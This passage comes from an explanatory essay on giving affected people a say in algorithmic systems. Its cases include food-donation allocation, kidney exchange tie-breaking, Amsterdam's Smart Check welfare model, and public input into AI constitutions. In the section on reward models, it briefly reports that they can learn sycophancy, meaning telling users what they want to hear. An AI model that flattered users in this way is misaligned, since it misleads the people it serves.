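The pantry gets 3 × 2 = 6 points, the shelter gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7 and the club gets 2. The shelter wins because no model ranks it last, even though three of the five models rank the pantry first. But if the club is closed that day, the pantry beats the shelter by three points to two. An option that no model ranks first can change the winner, so whoever draws up the list has some power over the result.

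All but one of the participants thought some groups should have more votes than others. On average they gave 46% of the votes to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. This gave each employee about 15 votes out of 100, compared with three for each person from a recipient organisation and fewer than two for each donor. The staff, who already ran the service, kept the most influence, this time with the other participants' agreement.

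### Fairer deliveries, in a simulation

Lee and colleagues tested the system on 1,760 past donations, using only organisations that were open and could handle that type of food.

| | Dispatchers | Preference models |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between organisations (0 = all get the same, 100 = one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of organisations that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
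| Median poverty rate in the recipients' area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance driven | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The food went to more organisations and to poorer areas, and the drives were slightly shorter. The charity did not have to sacrifice efficiency for equity, probably because dispatchers had been relying on memory and choosing organisations they had used recently.

Picking organisations at random would also have lowered the inequality score to 32, so the more even distribution is little evidence of the preference models' quality. Their advantage over random choice is that they favoured poorer areas. The study did not compare them with a simple formula that gives equal weight to distance and need, and Dawes's results suggest that such a formula might have done about as well. The study also could not show whether volunteers would have accepted the new deliveries, because the charity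 had not yet used the system.

Some of the benefits came from building the models rather than from running them. Employees discovered that they disagreed about whether to favour large or mid-sized organisations. They had also assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but some volunteers' models gave need equal weight.

### Who should get a kidney?

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used a similar method for a decision with much higher stakes. Some patients have a friend or relative who is willing to give them a kidney but medically incompatible. A kidney exchange arranges swaps, so that each donor's kidney goes to another pair's patient. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants, and sometimes several sets tie. The researchers used public preferences only to break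 these ties.

The researchers first asked 100 people on an online work platform which facts about patients a kidney policy morally should and should not consider. Age received the most mentions in favour, with 80, but the question had given it as an example. Health-related behaviour such as drinking received 53, and general health received 44. They dropped everything else, including whether patients had dependents, which 18 people had proposed.

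Another 289 people then compared eight invented patients in all 28 possible pairs. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before their diagnosis, and either had skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each patient i a score p_i such that

Pr[people choose i over j] = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

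The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank scored 1, and an otherwise identical patient with cancer in remission scored 0.236. The model therefore predicts that 81% of people (1 / 1.236) would choose the healthy patient over the one in remission. The 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in remission scored 0.003.

In simulations of five years of matching, about 62% of patients found a match whether or not the public's preferences were used to break ties. When they were used, patients of the most popular type found a match nearly twice as often as those of the least popular type. Almost all of the difference was among pairs with blood types that are hard to match.

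When Freedman and colleagues replaced the exact scores with almost equal numbers in the same order, the results stayed nearly the same. This makes the method less sensitive to errors in measuring how strongly people feel, as long as it gets the order right. The researchers don't recommend using their results in a real exchange. They say a real exchange should consult patients, donors, doctors and others, and give whoever makes the judgments access to expert advice. People who don't know the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission, for example, may give the cancer too much weight.

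### Do people give the same answer twice?

A preference model is useful only if people's answers today help predict what they would choose next week. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 questions, six of which appeared every time with the patients and their details in a different order. The main study's analysis included 52 people.

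People gave their usual answer 99% of the time when one patient was the obvious choice, but only 86% to 88% of the time on three controversial questions. If someone gives her usual answer 86% of the time, her answers on any two occasions will differ about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). Only five of the 52 people answered every repeated question the same way each time. People took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, so haste does not seem to explain the changes. They changed their answers most when their other answers suggested that they valued the two patients almost equally.

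The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. Two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of all possible questions, compared with 73.4% for models of two different people. Some disagreement is inevitable with so few answers, and even models of an imaginary person who followed a fixed rule agreed on only 88.6%. Still, a person's model from one session predicted their model from another session only slightly better than a stranger's model did.

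Combining many people's answers cancels out much of this noise, as it did for Goldberg's psychologists, but close results remain uncertain. On one question, people chose the first patient 52.9% of the time. Because so many individuals changed their answers, Boerstler and colleagues think it is hard to be confident that the group really preferred that patient.

A larger study by Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), *Moral Change or Noise?*, followed 404 people over three to five sessions and found that they departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question. Personal models made errors 16 percentage points more often for the least stable group than for the most stable one. This gap is partly inevitable because random answers can't be predicted. But for the least stable group, the models also tended to get worse as time passed after training, which suggests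 that some people's preferences were changing.

Many of the more stable participants relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on, but their choices don't show why. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, in which case a model should follow their later answers. Or they may have grown tired and stopped reading everything, in which case the earlier answers are a better guide.

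### Do the models reason as people do?

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) asked 20 members of the public to explain their choices between kidney patients. Ten of them used thresholds or other rules that a weighted sum cannot express. One person cared a great deal whether a patient had children but not whether they had one or two, because losing a parent would be terrible either way. A weighted sum has to count the second child as much as the first. Others cared about a patient's children only if they were young, so the weight they gave to having children depended on the children's ages.

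Lee and colleagues also tried neural networks and decision trees, but the weighted sum predicted their participants' choices best. Still, a model can predict most of a person's choices without following that person's reasoning, and it may then fail in unfamiliar cases. If it has learned to add the same amount to a patient's score for each child, it might rank a patient with five children far above one with two, when the person it represents would see no difference.

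Four of the 20 people changed their minds about what mattered while explaining their reasons. One had said that a patient's ability to work after the transplant should be irrelevant, then realised it might indicate quality of life. Six were unsure of some of their judgments, and some said that more information about the patients might change them. These people were still forming their views, so they had no finished set of preferences for a model to capture.

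### A new record of past judgments

Once people have answered the questions, their answers are historical judgments too, and a model trained on them has some of the same gaps as one trained on a college's old files. Its advantages are that the designers can choose whom to ask and can invent cases that make two goals conflict, like the choice between Grace and Hugo. But such cases are often close calls, so the most informative questions are also the ones that people answer least consistently. Software can pick each question based on earlier answers, but *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) warns that how well this works depends on the model's assumptions and on how much people's answers vary.

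Stakeholders' answers record their preferences only at the time they gave them. If the price of petrol doubled, the food charity's volunteers might care more about distance, but their models would still produce the same votes. The answers also cover only the options on offer. A pantry manager's model can rank her pantry against others, but she cannot use it to propose that the charity buy a refrigerated van. Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, point out that when designers collect and combine rankings, technical experts have often fixed the options in advance.

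*What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (Robertson and Salehi, 2020) illustrates the problem with school places in San Francisco. From 2011, families could rank any of the city's public schools, including 72 elementary schools, and an algorithm met their preferences as far as places allowed. The district hoped this would give children more equal access to good schools and make classrooms more diverse, but segregation got worse. In 2018 the school board voted to redesign the system.

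Robertson and Salehi argue that an algorithm that satisfied more preferences would not have solved this. Even if every child had got their first choice, the schools would have remained heavily segregated by race and income. Comparing schools took a lot of time, and well-off white parents tended to want the same few schools. Parents without a car could not realistically choose a school across the city if no school bus went there. A mother who ranks the nearest school first because she has no transport submits the same list as one who thinks it is excellent.

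A council representing African American parents wanted high-quality programmes in their own neighbourhoods, so that children would not have to leave to get a good education. The form had no space for this request because it only let families rank existing schools.

The assignment algorithm may be partly to blame for this, even though its job is to fill places and parents can campaign for better schools in other ways, as the council did when it made its case to the district. For many parents, the ranking was their only contact with the enrolment system, and filling it in took time they might have spent on anything else. San Francisco's system also differed from WeBuildAI in that it collected new rankings from each year's families and didn't use models to predict them. The rankings were up to date, so asking more often would not have helped. Families were also choosing for their own children,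 whereas the food charity's participants were judging what policy would be good for everyone.

### Asking again and talking first

Repeating the questions is a fairly simple remedy for the snapshot problem, and Boerstler and colleagues recommend it for difficult questions with serious consequences. Repetition also helps to distinguish noise from a change in preferences. Someone who chooses patient A, then B, then A, then B is probably wavering, while someone who chooses A twice and then B three times may have changed her mind. She may instead have got tired after the second session, so the designers still need to ask for her reasons.

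Discussing a choice before making it helps people form a view and can add new options. Robertson and Salehi suggest that families could discuss what the assignment system should aim for, using tools that show the effects of different rules. In 2014, a doctoral student used simulations to show San Francisco's officials that giving local children higher priority would hold back progress towards equal access. The officials rejected the idea, but families had no such tools. Meetings also take time, and Robertson and Salehi note that parents may need help with transport and childcare to attend.

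Designers can also let people inspect and correct the models of their preferences, as Lee and colleagues did. One volunteer noticed that he had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones. When he wrote his own rules, he decided that size should not matter, and he checked this against new cases. A man from a recipient organisation rejected the trained model, although it predicted 90% of his choices and his own rules predicted only 76%. He thought a policy should rest on principles, so he trusted his rules more than his answers to individual cases.

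The way the researchers asked the questions also affected the answers. One of the charity's employees gave more weight to poverty and income when she wrote rules, but thought about day-to-day problems such as travel time when she compared pairs. She liked using her rules to push herself beyond her usual thinking, yet chose the model trained on her comparisons because it fitted what mattered in practice. Both models represented her honestly, but her choice meant that her vote was based on something closer to how she already worked and left out some of her ideas about how the work could be better.

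### Choosing whose judgments count

People often disagree about whether an online comment is abusive, and training a model on the majority's labels discards everyone else's. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) keep the disagreement and let the designer decide whose judgments to use. They trained a system on 107,620 comments. Five people from a pool of 17,280 had rated each comment from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). The system learns to predict how each person in the pool would rate a new comment, using the comment's text, the person's other ratings, and details such as gender, race and politics.

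The designer then specifies a jury, for example six women and six men. The system draws many juries with that makeup from the people in the data, predicts each juror's rating and averages the ratings within each jury. It reports the median of these averages.

The make-up of the jury can decide the outcome. Suppose a comment insults a religious minority. The system predicts an average rating of 2 from members of that minority and 0.6 from everyone else, and the website removes comments that score 1 or more. If three of the 12 jurors belong to the minority, the score is (3 × 2 + 9 × 0.6) / 12 = 0.95, so the comment stays. If six do, the score is (6 × 2 + 6 × 0.6) / 12 = 1.3, so the website removes it.

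Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-white jurors and 31.5 times as many non-binary jurors as the dataset's own mix would have produced. Using these juries changed 14% of the decisions. The system also predicted individual jurors' ratings better than a standard model that gives one answer for everybody, with an average error of 0.62 points instead of 1.05.

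The 14% shows that it matters whose judgments a system learns from, but it doesn't show that the new decisions were better. The method makes the choice of jurors visible, so others can challenge it, and a community can change its jury without collecting new labels. But the people affected help choose the jurors only if the designer invites them to. If the system mispredicts the judgments of a whole group, adding more simulated jurors from that group will not correct the error.

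The jurors' ratings also still record what they thought at one time, and most jurors rated only about 20 comments. Real jurors can listen to each other and change their minds, as the editors using Wikibench did. A simulated jury has no such exchange of reasons, so the majority outvotes a juror even when her vote reflects something important that the others missed.

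## What do affected people ask for, and do they get it?

In a 2022 study of child welfare in the United States, many participants objected that designers were asking the wrong question. A simulated jury can't raise that objection, because it votes only on the cases its designer gives it.

American child protection agencies decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and an investigation can end with a child in foster care. Some agencies use predictive risk models, which learn from government records and score how likely a family is to harm a child. Researchers had mostly asked caseworkers and parents how such models should work. In *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (2022), Stapleton, Lee and colleagues asked whether agencies should use them at all. One of those colleagues, Haiyi Zhu, had proposed a method in 2018 that more or less assumes there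 will be an algorithm, since its second step is to choose algorithms.

### What parents and caseworkers wanted

Thirty-five people took part in seven online workshops. Fourteen were parents with personal experience of the system, and 20 had worked for an agency or studied child social work. Some belonged to both groups. Most participants were Black or Latina women in New York or California. Two workshops were for parents only, to avoid conflicts with people who had power over families like theirs.

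Each workshop began with 10 minutes on how the models work. The group then spent an hour on three questions. Two of these, what an ideal system for protecting children would achieve and how its workers would behave, did not mention the models. In the last 20 minutes, everyone wrote down at least four ideas for changing the models or the system and presented two of them to the others.

Of the 32 people who answered a survey, 19 disagreed that current models would lead to better outcomes and five agreed. Twenty-six did not trust the agencies to make unbiased decisions. They objected mostly to what agencies do with a score, so a more accurate model would not resolve these objections. One mother had called a domestic violence hotline for help, and the agency investigated her and removed her child. Parents expected to have to fight a computer as well as a caseworker. Caseworkers feared that they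 would be blamed if they overruled a score and a child died.

Some participants wanted to use the data to judge the agencies. One, a former foster child who now runs a private agency, said six past cases on a family's file mean the system failed to help that family six times. A risk model would normally treat the same six cases as evidence about the parents. Others suggested a tool for teachers and other people legally required to report suspected abuse. It would tell them when not to report and where the family could get help instead. Several wanted to use the models to decide who gets childcare or housing first, but others warned that families already avoid asking for help because it can lead to an investigation.

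If agencies kept the models, participants wanted strict rules on their use, regular tests for racial bias, more say for families, and models that did not use postcodes or demographic data. The last request conflicts with some technical research. Arnold and colleagues, for example, could correct the racial gap in bail scores only because they knew each defendant's race.

Many participants preferred changes that need no model. They asked for smaller caseloads, better pay and training, decisions by teams, new reporting laws, and money paid directly to families. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which has the best-known risk model, had paid the model's developers over $1 million. At one workshop, all four participants worked in the field and wanted to abolish the child welfare system, but two would have kept the models. Several parents who were very critical of the system wanted to shrink and reform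 it rather than abolish it.

In an earlier workshop study with an agency, Brown and colleagues asked about specific choices in a model's design. They also found distrust, and recommended more transparency and better communication. When only the model's settings are open for discussion, a mother who thinks the money should go towards families' rent can at most ask for her postcode to be left out of the model.

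Stapleton and colleagues conclude that agencies should not use these models at all, which goes further than their evidence supports. They recruited people through their own contacts and a parents' organisation, and their participants included only one former foster child and one adoptee. People whom an agency had failed to protect as children might want something different. The workshops also could not test whether smaller caseloads would keep children safer than a model does. But participants did propose options that would not have come up if they had been asked only about a model's settings.

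### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Welfare recipients in Amsterdam were able to say that a model should not exist, and the city went ahead with it anyway. The city knew the risks because a national algorithm had helped to cause false fraud accusations against nearly 35,000 parents who received childcare benefits, a scandal over which the Dutch government resigned in 2021. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), by reporters from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*, describes the city's attempt to do better.

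When somebody applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker reads the application and passes it to investigators if it looks suspicious. The investigators can demand bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit their home without warning. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the first screening. It hoped the system would flag fewer people, find errors in a larger share of the applications it flagged, and save €2.4 million a year.

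The model scored each application on 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets, past benefits and number of registered addresses. It learned from 3,400 past investigations. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city admitted that its label, "investigation worthy", left room for subjective interpretation. The records also covered only people whom somebody had already chosen to investigate, which is known as a selective labels problem. More than half of the training cases carried the label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people.

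City staff presented the plan in autumn 2021 to the Participation Council, a group of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups that advised the city. After two more meetings, the council recommended in March 2022 that the city stop. According to the city's account on openresearch.amsterdam, the council considered age and some other variables discriminatory, and it objected to the use of algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. It also thought that processing everyone's data was disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

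The city removed age and other variables that might lead to discrimination, and continued with the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, later said the council would never have backed the project because there was too much emotion in the group about the benefit system. The city's elected councillors had even less influence at this stage. They first heard of Smart Check in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to start.

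### Which mistakes count as unfair?

Before the pilot, the city ran the model on about a year of recent applications. Investigators checked the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first version.

| | Dutch nationals | Other nationals |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
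| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The second and fourth rows suggest that the model was unfair to foreigners. The third row suggests the opposite, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more often a mistake. If the groups really differ in how often their applications deserve investigation, making one of these measures more equal will make at least one of the others less equal.

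The city decided to equalise the second measure, so that each group would bear the same burden of needless investigations. To do this, it changed how much each past case counted in training. Cases worth investigating counted for less if the person had a non-Western nationality and for more if they had a Western one, and the city did the reverse for cases with nothing to find. This nearly closed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants, but it widened the gap in the third measure, and full-time parents fared worse compared with everyone else.

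Choosing between these measures requires no programming skill. The choice depends on whether a needless home visit is worse than a missed error, and for whom, and people who have had such visits know something about that. But the council had stopped taking part after six months because it objected to the whole project, so it was not there to advise.

### The pilot and its end

The city told the public, in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry on Smart Check, that the model judged applications better than staff did and treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. The pilot tested this claim on nearly 1,600 real applications in the spring and summer of 2023.

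Lighthouse Reports found that investigations increased, while the chance that an investigation would find something barely changed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than foreigners, reversing the nationality bias seen in the first tests. That reversal is harder to explain than the increase in investigations, which probably happened because the model's threshold was too low for ordinary applicants. The model had learned from files in which over half the cases deserved investigation, and the city could have raised the threshold to correct for this.

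The city gives a more favourable account, in which the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer people wrongly flagged, and the test for bias was inconclusive. The journalists' account of performance is more detailed and uses totals that the city calculated from the pilot data at their request. But comparisons with the old method are weak in both accounts. Lighthouse Reports says the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, which left no human decisions on the same applications for comparison, although the Pulitzer Center article describes a person also reviewing each application.

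It may be right to call the findings on bias "inconclusive". If half of all applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 100 people, a gap of 22% would mean about 55 women and 45 men, a difference that could easily happen by chance.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023 because the city could not be sure that the model did not discriminate. The city council agreed the following April. The city estimated that Smart Check had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

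In its account, the city credits citizen participation with a crucial role in developing the model. The Participation Council got variables removed. But in March 2022 it asked the city to stop, and the city stopped 20 months later because of the pilot's results and the political risk. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said the possibility of discrimination was one reason her group had opposed the pilot. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with endless paperwork, officials' distrust of recipients, and benefits that lagged behind the cost of living.

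The city abolished the council itself soon afterwards, in January 2024, because an evaluation had found that the system was not working properly. Gemeente Amsterdam (2024) gives no more detail and does not mention Smart Check. The council's successor, set up under rules published in Gemeente Amsterdam (2025), also has an advisory role.

### Arnstein's ladder

Sherry Arnstein, an American policy adviser, had described this kind of arrangement in a 1969 article on city planning, *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*. Her ladder has eight rungs, which rise with the power that citizens have over the result:

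- Manipulation and therapy are the lowest. Officials hold meetings to win people over or to correct their attitudes, and Arnstein did not count this as participation.
- Informing, consultation and placation come next. People can hear and be heard, and on the rung of placation some of them sit on advisory committees, but officials keep the right to decide. Arnstein called these three rungs tokenism.
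- Partnership, delegated power and citizen control are at the top. Citizens can negotiate with officials, hold most of the votes or run the programme themselves.

The Participation Council fits placation almost exactly. The child welfare workshops are harder to place. Stapleton and colleagues consider their study high on the ladder in one respect, because participants could reject the models altogether. But the researchers worked independently of any agency, and no agency had a reason to listen. Brown and colleagues asked narrower questions, but they worked with an agency that could act on the answers. Researchers may face a tradeoff between how much participants can discuss and how much they can decide.

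Sloane and colleagues, who warned of participation-washing, sort participation by purpose. In participation as work, people do work that a system depends on, often unpaid and without knowing it. The people whose past reverts trained Revert-Risk did this unknowingly, unlike the volunteers who labelled edits for ORES. In participation as consultation, designers ask for people's views at certain points in a project, as Amsterdam did. Participation as justice requires a lasting relationship in which the people affected share power over what gets built. The Scandinavian unions came closer to this than most later projects.

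"Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning" argues that designers cannot repair an unjust system by adding a workshop to it. If an agency can take a woman's children and she has no power over the agency, a meeting about its software does not change that. The meeting may even make matters worse, because the agency can then say it consulted her.

### How common is real influence?

Delgado and colleagues tried to find out how much power participants get in practice. They drew on nine traditions, from participatory design to social choice theory, to build a framework for comparing projects. It covers why a project needs participation, what is open for discussion, who takes part and in what form. It also places each project on a scale from consulting stakeholders to letting them own the project. They then applied the framework to 80 research papers whose authors called their work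 participatory AI, and interviewed 12 of those authors.

Most projects consulted people about details but did not let them make the main decisions. The interviewed researchers often wanted to share more power but lacked the time and money. Some relied on stand-ins for the people affected, either human representatives or algorithms such as preference models.

The framework also separates two reasons for involving people, that it should lead to a better system and that people have a right to a say in what affects them. A project that fails to improve anything counts against the first reason but not the second.

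A newer survey, *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), appears to contradict these findings. It includes 131 participatory AI projects, 95 of them from an earlier review. Communities led 39 of the projects, another 26 involved designing a system together, 22 gave people a role in governing one, and only six were public consultations. Participants helped define the problem in 85 projects and govern the system in 72, but helped train a model in only 16.

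However, the two surveys addressed different questions. Mushkani included a project only if public documents described a way for stakeholders to influence decisions, which excluded many of the weaker projects that Delgado and colleagues counted. The searches were mainly in English and German and depended on what organisations had published about themselves. Mushkani warns that the collection is not a census. It shows that people sometimes help decide what a system is for, but not how often they do or whether the systems turned out better.

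### Participation on paper

*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) offers an explanation for why consultation so often changes little. Public bodies have to document that they consulted people, and they document what fits on a form, such as the number of meetings or a list of concerns. A demand that the system should not exist fits no category, so it drops out of the record. Pandey and Saxena call this the "legibility trap" and looked for it in 22 documents from three American cases.

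Allegheny County's published answers about its risk model mention six meetings with the community. Other documents show that the people consulted were staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge. None of the documents in the study shows families taking part. The official reviews examined how accurate the scores were and how they affected racial gaps, so an objection that poverty is not evidence of bad parenting would have been outside their scope.

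Detroit police signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 without asking the public or the city council. At a council hearing in 2020, the activist Tawana Petty pointed out that the city was using the technology on Black residents while mainly white cities were banning it. A councillor replied that crime victims wanted every available tool, and the council approved the contract. A 2021 law requires a hearing and a council vote before the city acquires new surveillance technology, but police can bypass it in emergencies that they define themselves.

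Oakland, California, went further by making consultation a legal condition of approving surveillance technology. The city council must first consider the advice of a Privacy Advisory Commission and find that the benefits outweigh the costs. But consultation still depends on nine volunteers with no full-time staff, and a 2021 lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney of withholding documents that the commission had asked for.

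The comparison makes a good case that legal powers matter more than the number of meetings. The theory of the trap is less convincing, partly because it is hard to see what could refute it. Pandey and Saxena treat Oakland's partial success as a sign that the trap has moved elsewhere, not as evidence against it. Amsterdam also fits the theory badly. The city stated the council's call to stop plainly on its own website, so the paperwork did not hide the refusal, but the council had no power to enforce it.

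Affected people can also exert power outside any official process. In St Paul, Minnesota, parents and teachers organised against an algorithm meant to predict which children would get into trouble with the law, and blocked it.

### The case for limited consultation

Officials and developers can reasonably reply that consultation can still improve a design when an agency keeps the final decision, as the removal of age from Smart Check shows. Someone also has to make the decision when stakeholders disagree. A city answers to taxpayers and future applicants as well as to the members of one council, and must obey national law. After the investigation came out, a spokesperson for Amsterdam said that the Dutch welfare system obliges cities to punish people and limits what they can change.

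The most serious reply is that rejecting a tool leaves existing human decisions in place. Amsterdam had tested its caseworkers for bias, which few public bodies do before introducing a model, and found they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. When the pilot ended, those caseworkers took over again. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a decision to go back to the analog process", with its own biases. An ethical review that Allegheny County commissioned similarly identified "significant ethical issues in not using the most accurate risk prediction measure".

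This argument depends on evidence that the tool is better, which Amsterdam's pilot did not provide. In Allegheny County, a study by Cheng and colleagues, which Pandey and Saxena cite, found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity between the rates at which reports about Black and white children led to an investigation. Caseworkers who saw the scores but used their own judgment reduced it to 9%. Replacing human judgment with a score is therefore not automatically fairer, although the smaller disparity does not prove that the caseworkers made better decisions about each child.

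The reply also assumes that the only choice is between the tool and the current system. The parents and caseworkers in the child welfare study proposed several alternatives. In Amsterdam, Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city and opposed Smart Check, suggested an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. When reporters asked Van der Vliet about discrimination in the existing system, she said her group had always pointed it out. The city promised a report on bias in its human decisions but had postponed it several times by June 2025, when the investigation came out.

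## Can participation shape general-purpose AI models?

Welfare recipients in Amsterdam could object to a model that their city had built for a single purpose. People in many countries use chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude for help with essays, contracts, medical worries and family quarrels. No council represents everyone these chatbots affect, and it is hard to say what such a council would discuss. Developers have still tried to involve the public, mostly by asking groups of about a thousand people how a model should behave.

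### Ratings and written principles

During post-training, developers tune a language model to give the kind of answers people want. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers to the same question. Developers fit a reward model to their choices, often with the Bradley–Terry formula that the kidney study used. The reward model then scores new answers, and training makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring answers.

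These ratings are historical judgments, so the 2018 argument applies to them. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* that reward models learn from millions of noisy human judgments and can pick up unintended tendencies, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). If raters prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model learns to reward agreement.

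Still, a model trained on ratings can become better at a task than its raters, because it is limited more by how well they judge the results than by how well they do the task themselves. Someone who can't write a good sonnet may be able to pick the better of two, and can keep doing so as the model's sonnets improve.

Constitutional AI, a method developed at Anthropic, replaces some of the ratings with a set of written principles called a constitution. A model reads two answers and chooses the one that fits a principle better, and these choices guide the training.

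A principle can state an aim that nobody has yet met. Every rater may have some prejudices, but a developer can still write the principle "choose the less prejudiced answer". The model only has to find the better of two imperfect answers, and many such choices can move its behaviour towards the aim. However, the model's idea of prejudice comes from human writing and earlier ratings, so past judgments still affect how it applies the principle.

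### A constitution from the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tested whether the public could write the principles (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). They recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. They excluded people who had never heard of generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

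The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They could add a statement after voting on 30, and in total they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. One proposal they removed as irrelevant was that the AI should report illegal activity. A constitution could not give the model any means of doing that, so the request was outside what participants could change.

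To choose among the rest, the researchers sorted people into groups with similar voting patterns, which produced two groups. They then scored each statement by multiplying the shares that agreed in each group:

score = Pr[agree | group A] × Pr[agree | group B]

Suppose group A has 900 members and group B has 100. If 95% of A and 50% of B support a statement, it scores 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475, although 90.5% of all participants support it. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would get in. The researchers set this cut-off by taking the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution.

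This rule selects improvements that nearly everybody already wants, which protects a minority from having principles forced on it. It also excludes any idea that one group mostly rejects, however good, and most moral reforms were controversial for a long time before they were widely accepted.

The public's constitution shared only about half of its ideas with Anthropic's. It put more weight on impartiality, answers that are easy to understand, and adapting to people with disabilities.

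Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the human helpfulness ratings used in training. The models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics. They also took a test of stereotypes, with questions that don't give enough information to answer, where the correct response is to say so. The public model was less biased in all nine categories, with the largest difference in the disability category.

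Human raters found the two models about equally helpful. Their ratings differed slightly on harm, by 22 Elo points, which means one model would win about 53% of comparisons. This score is labelled "harmlessness" in the paper's text but "harmfulness" in its table, so it is unclear which model did better.

The researchers also compared the models' answers to opinion polls with those of real Americans. The public model resembled people of every political leaning slightly less, by two or three percentage points. The researchers think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. People had asked for an impartial model, and a model that follows this request imitates their opinions less. A model trained to predict their poll answers would have resembled them more.

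The experiment is good evidence that changing the constitution changed the model, but weaker evidence that participation mattered, since Anthropic's staff could have added a principle about disability themselves. The researchers also had no direct measure of how well either model followed its principles, and they left the model to resolve any conflicts between principles.

### What OpenAI asked, and what it changed

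OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company's models should behave. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 chatbot requests, chosen because people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. For each request, they ranked four answers and explained their ranking.

Few people would read the whole Spec, so the researchers had a language model rank the same answers according to it. The participants agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty and fairness, and lower on political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories. The 80% may overstate support for the Spec itself, because the ranking model had already been trained on human preferences and may have interpreted the Spec in line with them.

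The researchers then turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways, once with a language model and once by having a person read the responses. The person inferred that participants would want a chatbot to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automatic method missed. OpenAI's staff reviewed the proposals and decided which to accept.

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consulting firm's summary of the study, gives the results:

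- OpenAI adopted a clarification about political content. The Spec already allowed general persuasive writing, and the new wording made clear that this covers any political topic, politician or party, provided that the writing is for a broad audience and does not manipulate particular groups.
- It refused to allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups, which many participants wanted, because of the risk of political targeting on a huge scale.
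- It postponed allowing erotica for consenting adults. Many participants supported this and OpenAI had already intended it, but the company said that safeguards needed more work.

The change OpenAI adopted clarified an existing rule, while it deferred or rejected the two larger requests. Its reason for refusing tailored political content is serious, because a participant who sees one letter to one voter cannot easily judge the effect of a campaign sending ten million different letters. But the participants never had a chance to consider that reason and answer it. OpenAI acknowledges that participants judged each case in isolation and that it did not ask them afterward whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

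A ranking also doesn't show why somebody preferred an answer, just as "rejected" doesn't show why a recruiter turned an applicant down. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) used another part of the same study to address this. After ranking the answers, participants rated six possible criteria for a good answer from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. For a question about whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, participants wanted evidence from real trials and no hint that poor people are lazy.

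Criteria can ask for something that none of the four answers contains, so they can express an improvement as well as a preference. After cleaning, the researchers had about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests. In the full version, each criterion counts in proportion to

average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

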